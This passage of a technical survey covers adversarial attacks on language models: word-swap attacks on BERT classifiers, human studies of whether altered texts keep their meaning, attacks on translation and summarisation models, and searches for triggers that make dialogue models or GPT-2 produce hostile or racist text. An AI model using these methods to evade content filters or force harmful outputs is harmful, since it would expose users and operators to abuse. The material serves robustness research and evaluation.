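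Random order does surprisingly well here, given how badly it did in TextFooler's test. In that test, Jin's group held the share of changed words fixed, so each poor choice left fewer changes for other words, whereas the benchmark let the search continue through the entire text. Ranking therefore helps most when the attacker wants few changes. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, successful attacks changed 7.5% of the words with random order and 5.1% with deletion ranking.

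Berger and colleagues went further and asked whether the attack needs a search at all. They ran DiscreteZOO on the same benchmark, along with rules that simply take a random neighbour or the farthest permitted one. The strict setting requires a cosine similarity between words of at least 0.9 and a BERTScore of at least 0.9, as well as the same part of speech. The loose setting lowers both thresholds to 0.7, and the last column has no filters. Success rates and queries against BERT on MR were:

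| Search | Strict | Loose | No filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Random neighbours, repeated | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 78.8% (68) | 99.8% (148) |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% (33) | 60.5% (66) | 97.9% (119) |
| Beam of 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100.0% (2,504) |

They conclude that simple rules rival elaborate searches and that the benchmark can't be used to tell which search is better. The first and last columns support this. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours, so a search has almost no replacements to choose from, and without filters nearly every attack succeeds.

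The loose setting, which appears only in the appendix, is much less favourable to their argument. There, beam search beat repeated random choice by 26 percentage points, and DiscreteZOO did worse than deletion ranking for about the same number of queries. Without filters, the random rule also changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for deletion ranking, and it could replace the same word several times, drifting further from the original each time. Simple rules are therefore a strong baseline for success rate, but a poor one for an attacker who also wants small changes.

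### Compared with gradient attacks

The clearest advantage of these attacks is that they need no access to the target's parameters. They do need its scores, however. If a service returns only a label, deleting a word usually produces no visible change, so there is nothing to rank. On AG News articles, the main differences from GBDA are:

| | GBDA | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Parameters and gradients | Scores for each label | Scores for each label |
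| BERT's accuracy | 95.1% → 3.5% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 94.2% → 10.6% |
| Work per article | 100 gradient steps with ten samples each, then up to 100 draws | 357 queries | 213 queries |
| Source of fluency | Penalty from a language model | Filters on part of speech and sentence similarity | Predictions from a masked language model |

GBDA leaves the classifier with the lowest accuracy, but it also uses the most computation, running about 1,000 forward and backward passes per article before it samples a text. The attacks also differ in the classifiers they target and the limits on changes to the text, so the accuracy gap between them is only approximate.

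Roth and colleagues favour language-model predictions over embedding neighbours for fluency, because the predictions take account of context and rarely include obscure words that would look suspicious. But they require a large extra model and slow generation, since the attack can't reuse one text's candidates for another. Unlike GBDA, BERT-Attack converts its proposals to ordinary words, so it can also attack models whose vocabulary differs from its language model's, such as word-level LSTMs.

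*Searching for a Search Method* compares gradients and outputs as ways of ranking words. Ranking by the size of the gradient saved many queries, but ranking by the outputs after deleting each word or replacing it with an unknown symbol had at least as high a success rate in 12 of the 15 settings. On SNLI with HowNet candidates, the gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of pairs, compared with 82.6% for random order. These results concern only the choice of position, because every version used the classifier's outputs to choose the replacement. The TextGrad experiments suggest that outputs are also better for choosing the replacement, since greedy search beat HotFlip on all five datasets with candidates generated in the same way.

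An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer, and these attacks transfer poorly on long texts. IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT reduced an LSTM's accuracy only from 89.8% to 85.1%. Transfer was better on SNLI, where sentence pairs altered to fool BERT reduced the accuracy of ESIM, an LSTM-based model, from 86.5% to 54.6%. But some of the errors that BERT and ESIM shared may be correct answers to pairs whose true label changed when words were replaced.

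## Whether altered texts keep their meaning and label

A classifier has made an error on an altered text only if its new label is wrong for that text. Human checks have cast doubt on this for several attacks, including TextGrad. Write $f$ for the classifier and $c(x)$ for the label that a careful reader would give to a text $x$. If the classifier was right about the original, the attack succeeds only if

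$$f(x') \ne c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') = c(x).$$

Most published success rates measure only whether the model's output changes, not whether the correct output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attack defeats its purpose if both change, and that few of the papers they reviewed had considered this. The requirement also applies to newer classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning.

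Keeping the label and keeping the meaning are different standards. Changing "a riveting film" to "a decent film" alters the meaning of a review but leaves it positive. More rarely, a change keeps the meaning but alters the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a text to be classified as modern or Early Modern English. Studies of validity differ in which standard they apply, and this explains much of their apparent disagreement.

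### What automatic measures miss

Asking people about every altered text is slow and expensive, so attacks rely on automatic measures instead. A text whose meaning has changed can satisfy any of them:

- **Number of edits.** TextFooler changed one word in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", replacing "hardly" with "just". BERT went from 83.9% confidence in "negative" to 99.8% in "positive", and a reader might well lean the same way.
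- **Similarity of word embeddings.** A near neighbour can be wrong in context, as when TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".
- **Similarity of sentence encodings.** The encoder compresses the whole text into one vector, and a single changed word may hardly move it, even if that word reverses the verdict.
- **Perplexity.** An antonym can be just as fluent as the word it replaces.
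- **Grammar checks.** "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" contains no grammatical error.

Searching makes these weaknesses worse because the attack tries candidates until one gets past both the classifier and the filter, so it tends to find mistakes in both. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested this by attacking the similarity measures directly. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE use, was fairly robust, but BERTScore, the basis of GBDA's similarity penalty, was "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint.

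### Setting the filters by human judgement

Morris and colleagues had crowd workers rate texts altered by TextFooler and by the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each altered text. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

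The original evaluations of both attacks by human judges had been more favourable. Morris and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the question the judges were asked. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the other words change the meaning.

They then looked for filter settings at which people would agree that the meaning survived. This required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentence encodings. (They list TextFooler's own word threshold as 0.5, although the paper that introduced the attack gives 0.7.) They added a grammar checker and ran TextFooler's search again on BERT under the new rules:

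| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop comes from the word threshold. Removing it alone raised the success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing the sentence threshold and 15.0% for removing the grammar checker.

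TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack because TextFooler's filters were looser. With the same filters for both, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, on 95.0% of MR texts against 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and on 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict filters. It needed more than 40 times as many queries.

The strict success rates probably understate how many valid attacks exist, because a threshold chosen so that people agree on average also rejects good substitutions with lower scores. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

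### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues used texts from AG News and Yelp to test four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 pairs shown in a short surrounding passage. On the 1-to-7 scale, 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. In context, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's averaged above 5, even though BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity filter of the four.

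Most altered texts contain several swaps. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\hat p(\text{valid}) = \sum_{i} \hat p(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

where $\hat p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of swaps that people accepted. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. The totals come to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the source of the paper's claim that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

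The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but argue that the estimate, if anything, favors the attacks, because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. The formula can also underestimate the share of valid texts, because some texts are easier to alter harmlessly than others, so acceptable swaps will cluster. Suppose that 48% of swaps are acceptable in half of the texts and none in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of the texts with two swaps are valid, twice the figure from the formula. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a success rate based on swaps that people mostly reject is still poor evidence.

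TextFooler's similarity check allows a text to drift from the original. When Hauser and colleagues kept the thresholds but always compared with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. This result is firmer because the comparison doesn't rely on human judgement. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%.

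### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, applied the looser standard, under which readers need only give an altered text its original label. They ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, and recruited 378 adults through university networks, social media and a crowdsourcing platform. Each participant first judged five altered and five unaltered texts without seeing the other version of each. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, and finally compared those four with the originals.

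Participants gave the correct original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the mislabelling. The paper concludes that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but that figure doesn't subtract the 11% of unaltered texts that participants also mislabelled.

Four of the attacks also appear in the study by Hauser and colleagues:

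| Attack | Swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser) | Texts in which every swap does, estimated (Hauser) | Texts that keep their label (Dyrmishi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but support very different conclusions. Nearly all of TextFooler's successes are invalid under the stricter standard, but in the study with the looser one, readers labelled its texts almost as accurately as unaltered reviews, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sentiment classifier only has to get the label right, so most of TextFooler's successes look like real errors on clumsily worded reviews, and the title *BERT is Robust!* is an overstatement. BAE does badly under both standards. Readers' labels for its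 texts were little better than chance, so many of its successes may not be classifier errors.

All nine attacks did poorly on naturalness. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, but only 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of the changed words. Morris and colleagues had found something similar on MR, where workers told TextFooler's texts from real ones with 69.2% accuracy. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts, which makes readers more suspicious. That choice probably doesn't explain the mislabelling, since they found no correlation between the share of changed words and readers' accuracy.

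Automatic grammar checks did not match readers' judgement. Participants, who could see the originals, said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, whereas the LanguageTool checker found errors in 17.7%.

The paper's claim that grammatical errors did not make readers suspicious is less convincing. The questionnaire asked whether a text followed the rules of grammar, but the analysis seems to have counted "yes" as meaning that the text had errors. If "yes" is instead taken to mean that the text had no errors, the same table shows that people suspected 73.0% of the altered texts they thought were ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought were correct, as one would expect.

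### Correcting a success rate

A human check can be combined with a reported success rate by multiplication. If an attack changes the classifier's label on a share $s$ of texts, and readers judge a share $v$ of those successes to be valid, the valid success rate is $s \times v$. With invented numbers, an attack that reports 90% success, of which 40% is valid, has a valid success rate of

$$0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.36,$$

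or 36%. A second invented attack that reports only 60%, of which 80% is valid, reaches 48%. The weaker-looking attack has found more real errors.

The corrected figure is a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve. Most searches stop at the first text that changes the label. If that text is invalid, a longer search might still find a valid one, so the failure is little evidence that the classifier is robust. Filtering during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, lets the attack continue past invalid texts.

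People can also check every text before it enters a benchmark. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) showed each altered text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), around 90% of the generated texts had changed in meaning or divided the annotators. The filtered benchmark provides much better evidence of errors, but its texts are fixed, so it can't show what an attacker could find against a new model.

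### When unnatural text is good enough

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter doesn't need it to look untouched. They say a real attacker has to fool the detector and keep the harmful meaning, both with little effort, and that small edits and good prose matter less. This answers the complaint that altered texts look odd, but it doesn't justify attacks that change the meaning, since a message that is no longer abusive is of no use to its sender.

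Their tests give the argument some support. On a dataset of hateful and ordinary tweets, TextFooler succeeded in 10.4% of cases, while the character-level attack DeepWordBug, in its stronger setting, succeeded in 85.4%. But unnatural edits do not always work. On emails from the SpamAssassin collection, none of the attacks they tried succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The tightest rule allows only changes that nobody could detect. Looser rules require that the original content survives, that the input looks genuine, or that it carries some payload of the attacker's choosing. At the far end the attacker may submit anything, and there is then no original whose label could change. Much of the literature on text attacks aims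 for natural text, which has to pass as ordinary writing. An unrestricted attack may use any string that does the job. Which kind matters depends on the application:

| Application | What has to survive | Does the text have to look natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse aimed past a filter | The abusive meaning | No |
| Pirated documents or video | The content | No, because the audience wants it and will put up with visible changes |
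| Spam and fake news | The pitch or the false claim | Not strictly, but people respond better to fluent text |
| A plagiarised paper | The content | Yes, and the grammar has to be correct |
| Worst-case testing of a classifier | The correct label | No |
| Estimating errors on everyday text | The correct label | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues accept misspelt and ungrammatical examples in training data if the aim is to make a model more robust, whereas Chen and colleagues want high-quality ones. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to one copy of the MR training set and 825 texts made under their strict filters to another. The TextFooler texts slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the filtered texts slightly raised it. Neither set made the model noticeably harder to attack.

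### Recent checks, and language models as judges

Human checks of two newer attacks also found that few altered texts kept their meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to fool misinformation classifiers, reports that annotators found the meaning preserved in only 11% of its altered texts, far below what the automatic scores had suggested. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of texts kept their meaning, 63% changed in meaning and 30% were nonsensical. It attributes most of the changed meanings to replacements from a masked language model. However, the sample was unusually hard for the attack, since 96% of the texts targeted an adversarially trained classifier.

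Several recent papers use a language model instead of people to judge whether altered texts are valid. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to check texts from five attacks that see only the classifier's chosen label. On MR, GPT-4o judged between 28% and 38% of the altered texts to be fluent, and between 61% and 66% to have kept their original label. It labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The lower rate on altered texts could mean that many labels changed, but the altered wording may also have misled GPT-4o, and its scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

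*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgments of equivalence with people's. Two annotators and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite decided whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to their originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one annotator, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The model therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators' disagreement also means that equivalence is a matter of opinion in a fair number of cases.

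That result may not carry over to other judges or attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples, but the task was different: the judges had to decide whether attacks on chat models had worked. It found that the judges' accuracy could fall almost to chance on the kinds of text that attacks produce, and that their mistakes inflated the reported success rates.

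Language models may be more useful for writing the altered texts. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and models rewrote statements to mislead a classifier, and other participants rated how well each version fitted a summary of the original. The human rewrites fitted less well than the original statements, so the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293. The models' rewrites showed no such drop, and the researchers kept all 278.

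## From a class label to a target text

A classifier assigns one label from a short list, so an attacker can express the desired error as a loss on a single probability. A generative model produces text one token at a time, with each token depending on the text so far. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 2.7 × 10¹³ possible three-token outputs. Gradient methods still work because the probability of an output is a product of next-token probabilities, which the model already computes. It is harder to decide which outputs count as a successful attack.

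### The probability of a target text

Suppose an attacker wants a weather assistant to answer "rain is likely", and each word is one token. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of this answer to an input $x$ is

$$p(\text{rain is likely} \mid x) = p(\text{rain} \mid x)\; p(\text{is} \mid x, \text{rain})\; p(\text{likely} \mid x, \text{rain is}).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss:

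$$L = -\log p(\text{rain} \mid x) - \log p(\text{is} \mid x, \text{rain}) - \log p(\text{likely} \mid x, \text{rain is}).$$

For an input $x$ and a target $y$ of $m$ tokens, the loss is $-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ are the target tokens before position $t$. Each term is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier whose labels are the vocabulary tokens. The attacker supplies the earlier target tokens instead of having the model generate them, and one backward pass then gives the gradient for every input token.

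If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the target answer has a probability of 0.09 and the loss is 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 2.41. But a low loss does not guarantee that the model outputs the target. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token. If "sun" has a probability of 0.4 at the first step, against 0.2 for the target token, the answer begins with "sun", and the other two terms are calculated for a first token that the model does not produce. Raising the probability of "likely" from 0.5 to 0.9 would then cut the loss by 0.59 without changing the answer.

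An attacker who wants a forecast of rain might accept "Expect showers" or many other wordings. The natural objective would be the total probability of all acceptable answers, but nobody can list them. Attacks therefore use substitutes, such as the probability that a single word appears anywhere in the output, or the probability of a sample of target texts. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) optimises only a short opening, because there is often no one exact target.

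### Removing or replacing a word in a translation

In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two words that differ by one character. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) cites this case and extends HotFlip to search for such errors. The models it attacks translate German, French and Czech into English and read the source text character by character.

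An untargeted attack raises the loss on the whole reference translation. This was a poor test of an attack, because random edits did nearly as much damage. Inserting one character into every word lowered the French system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from about 37 to 4.74 when the insertions were chosen using the gradient and to 4.85 when they were random.

The gradient was far more useful for attacks with specific goals. To mute a word $w$, the attacker maximises $-\log p(w)$ at that word's position and ignores the rest of the output. To replace it with a different word $w'$, the attacker minimises $-\log p(w')$ there. Either attack counts as a success only if the rest of the translation stays close enough to the original, as measured by BLEU. Changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" in a German sentence turned the name into "Rutgers" in the English translation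 and left the other words unchanged.

Successful muting took an average of 1.9 character changes in French and German and 1.5 in Czech, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. Pushing a chosen word into the output was much harder. The attack succeeded most often when the new word was already the model's second choice, and its success rate was more than ten times lower when the word was the hundredth choice. Any error on a two-label task produces the label the attacker wants, but when a model chooses among tens of thousands of words, most targets rank far below its first choice.

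Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained models on edits chosen using gradients. This raised the French model's BLEU score from 5.36 to 31.94 against an attack that made one edit per word, with almost no loss on clean text. The model scored only 7.78 on words with randomly scrambled letters, a change it had not seen in training.

### Changing a whole summary

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked LSTM models that write one-line news summaries or translate English into German. They put a margin loss on the logits at every output position. Let $\phi_{t,k}$ be the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, and $s_t$ the word originally there. Up to a constant, their non-overlapping loss is

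$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big(\phi_{t,s_t} - \max_{k \ne s_t} \phi_{t,k} + \kappa,\ 0\Big),$$

which reaches zero when another word leads by $\kappa$ at each of the $M$ positions.

Their other loss makes a chosen set of keywords $K$ appear, in any position:

$$\sum_{w \in K} \min_{t}\ \max\Big(\max_{k \ne w} \phi_{t,k} - \phi_{t,w} + \kappa,\ 0\Big).$$

If a keyword's score is 4, 1.5 and 6 below the highest-scoring word's at three positions, the minimum picks the second position, where the gap is smallest. A mask excludes any position where a keyword already scores highest, so that the attack doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

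Seq2Sick searches for the input by taking gradient steps on the embeddings and projecting them to real words at each iteration. Projecting only once, at the end, failed on all 100 news items that Cheng and colleagues tried. Seq2Sick also penalizes the distance from each perturbed vector to its nearest word to help the search. A second penalty, the group lasso, adds up the lengths of the perturbations, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2$, and treats all the coordinates of a word as one group. It shortens every word's perturbation by a fixed amount and sets any perturbation shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, perturbations of length 0.3 and 2.0 become 0 and 1.5, so the first word stays the same and only the second can change. A squared penalty would have shrunk both perturbations without setting either to zero.

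The success rates, with the average number of words changed in brackets, were:

| Goal | Summaries of Gigaword news (30.1 words on average) | Translation (11.5 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 86.0% (2.17) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 100% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 69.6% (5.3) |

These figures overstate the fault in the models. The non-overlapping test compares outputs position by position, so it counts "a vision for the world" as entirely different from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world", though they share three words. The keyword examples are even weaker evidence of a fault. To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". To get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into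 a German translation, it put the word "dog" into the English, which the model correctly translated as "Hund".

Cheng and colleagues report that a sentiment classifier's label changed for only 2.2% of 500 altered news sentences, which they take as evidence that the sentences kept their meaning. But two sentences can have the same sentiment and report completely different events.

### Meaning lost in the input and in the output

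For a classifier, an altered text is a fair test if its correct label stays the same. A translation has no label to hold fixed, and almost any change of wording should change it a little. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore compare the damage on the two sides. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity of the altered input to the original, from 0 to 1. Let $q$ be the similarity of the original output to the reference translation and $q'$ that of the output after the attack. The relative loss in the output is

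$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{q - q'}{q}\Big),$$

and they suggest counting an attack as successful if $s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$. This is the same as $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the output has to lose more than the input did. If an edit leaves the input 0.85 similar and lowers the translation's score from 0.60 to 0.45, the output has lost 0.25, the input 0.15, and the total is 1.10.

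They used the swap score to replace three words per sentence under three rules. The first allowed any word, the second only the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and the third only misspellings made by swapping letters inside the word (or, failing that, repeating its last letter). From French to English, the averages were:

| Allowed replacements | LSTM reading words: input similarity + output loss | Transformer reading word pieces: input similarity + output loss |
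|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 + 0.256 = 0.999 | 0.727 + 0.253 = 0.979 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 + 0.152 = 0.928 | 0.765 + 0.186 = 0.952 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 + 0.236 = 1.102 | 0.880 + 0.179 = 1.058 |

Only the misspellings passed consistently across all the models and languages. The unrestricted attack damaged the output most, but roughly in proportion to its damage to the input. For instance, it replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building"), which made the original question impossible for any translator to recover.

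chrF, the similarity measure used in these figures, counts shared runs of characters, which favours misspellings. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the nearest neighbours score higher on input similarity for German and Czech under another metric, METEOR. They chose chrF because it agreed best with human ratings, but the correlations were only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, and 0.38 for the misspelled French sentences alone. The threshold of 1 is also a convention. An attack that destroys 60% of the input's meaning and 70% of the output's would pass, although its input would no longer be a paraphrase of the original.

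Misspelled inputs were useful training data. When an LSTM was trained only on them, its chrF on ordinary French text barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.6, and its relative loss under the misspelling attack fell from 23.6% to 15.7%. Training only on unrestricted replacements lowered the ordinary score to 53.4 and left the model slightly more vulnerable to misspellings. Those inputs often no longer matched the translations the model was trained to produce.

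### Searching for inputs that produce a chosen sentence

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any input would make a dialogue model produce a given hostile sentence, such as "shut up", instead of altering an existing input. The input did not have to preserve any original meaning, because a help desk should never give this response, whatever the user writes.

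The first attempt was a relaxation, tested on a model trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Optimising free embeddings made the model produce 95% of a list of ordinary responses, and optimising one-hot vectors with a penalty to keep them sparse made it produce 63.4%. After conversion to real words, the figure was 0%, an extreme case of the discretisation gap.

The main method works only with real words. It takes one position at a time, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacements, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. It sweeps through the input until nothing improves, and repeats the search from ten random inputs. On the ordinary responses, where a suitable input is known to exist, the method found one for 82.8% of the targets. Few papers in this literature include such a check, which makes a failure on other targets some evidence that no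 suitable input exists.

A target can count as found in several ways. The strictest is that greedy decoding produces it. Two weaker tests apply to models that choose words at random according to their probabilities. They require the target's words to be at least as probable as the average word of real replies in the test data, either every one of them or only on average. For models with attention, a mechanism that lets the model weigh each input word separately as it writes, the shares of targets found were:

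| Targets and test | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Hostile, every word probable enough | 16.7% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| Hostile, probable enough on average | 57.7% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
| The same, with a plausible input | 49.2% | 19.6% | 60.8% |
| Random strings of common words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Switchboard contains polite telephone conversations, and OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue, much of it rude. An input is plausible here if a language model assigns it about the same probability as real user messages.

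The larger percentages do not mean that users would often see these replies. On the Ubuntu data, the threshold is an average log-probability of about −3.9 per word, or a probability of about 2% per word. A five-token sentence that only just meets it comes up about three times in a billion samples. He and Glass show that the models assign many hostile sentences at least as high an average probability per word as genuine replies. They attribute this to training that teaches a model what to say but includes no examples of what to avoid. The zero for random strings illustrates how a generator's tendency to produce grammatical text limits what an attacker can extract from it.

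### A trigger for generated text

The trigger search that Wallace and colleagues used on classifiers needs only a new loss to work on GPT-2. One fixed trigger cannot force one exact continuation, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written. Wallace and colleagues therefore targeted a type of content, averaging the loss over thirty manually written racist statements of about ten words each. They left the user's text out of the optimisation because including it made little difference.

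The result was a nonsensical sequence of six tokens. With this trigger, 63% of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) contained an explicitly racist statement. When the prompt was just one word from the trigger, 2% of samples did, so the topic that word introduces cannot explain the 63% rate. The same trigger produced racist statements in 58% of samples from a version three times the size, a difference well within chance for 100 samples. Both models date from 2019 and were not trained to refuse anything.

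The printed loss is $\sum_t \log(1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target's token at position $t$, instead of the usual $-\sum_t \log p_t$. Both fall as the target becomes more likely, but they weight tokens differently. The derivative with respect to the token's own logit is $-p_t$ for the printed loss and $-(1 - p_t)$ for the usual one. For a token with a probability of 1%, these are $-0.01$ and $-0.99$, so the printed loss gives unlikely tokens almost no weight. If the search used the loss as printed, it would have worked mainly on target tokens that were already likely under GPT-2.

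### Trigger search as a way of writing prompts

A search that finds words to ruin a model's accuracy can also find words to improve it. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, turned trigger search round in this way to test what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before any training on a specific task. They attach a few shared tokens and a blank to each film review, and read the sentiment from the word that the model predicts for the blank. If $V_y$ is a set of words that stand for label $y$, then

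$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x, \text{prompt}).$$

The set of words for the positive label might include "marvelous". A small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the blank picks these words automatically. Some of its choices, such as "Cris", make no obvious sense.

The search works like the trigger search, but it starts from blanks and raises the probability of the correct label. It ranks candidate words $w$ by $e_w \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, which is the swap score without the old token's term. That term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.

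On SST-2, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with a prompt found this way, 85.2% with one written by hand, and 96.7% after conventional training on the task. BERT reached 82.3% with a prompt found this way and 63.2% with a handwritten one. The best RoBERTa prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. On a balanced set of sentence pairs with three labels, where guessing gives 33.3%, BERT reached 55.4% and RoBERTa 69.3% with prompts found this way.

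Most of the model's ability to do the task must have been there before the search, even though the search uses thousands of labelled reviews. The search produces only five tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and these hold fewer than 80 bits, far too little to store what the reviews contain. The comparison with handwritten prompts is weaker evidence for the method, because Shin and colleagues tried only one handwritten prompt for sentiment but ran the search for two days on eight graphics cards.

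### Searching for the prompt and the output together

All these methods fix the target, or a set of targets, in advance. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, let the output vary too. An auditor writes a function $\varphi(x, o)$ that scores a prompt $x$ and an output $o$, for example by how French the prompt looks and how English the output. The task is to find a high-scoring pair in which $o$ is what the model generates from $x$ by greedy decoding. That condition has no useful derivative, so they replace it with a reward for probable outputs:

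$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \varphi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

If $p(o \mid x)$ exceeds one half, greedy decoding is certain to produce $o$. This probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of the tokens in $o$, so each of them must also exceed one half, which makes each token the most likely choice at its step. In practice, much smaller values of $p(o \mid x)$ were often enough.

Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. HotFlip's gradient is misleading for tokens of the output, and the weather example shows why. Suppose ARCA is choosing a new middle word $v$ for "rain is likely":

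$$\log p(o \mid x) = \log p(\text{rain} \mid x) + \log p(v \mid x, \text{rain}) + \log p(\text{likely} \mid x, \text{rain}, v).$$

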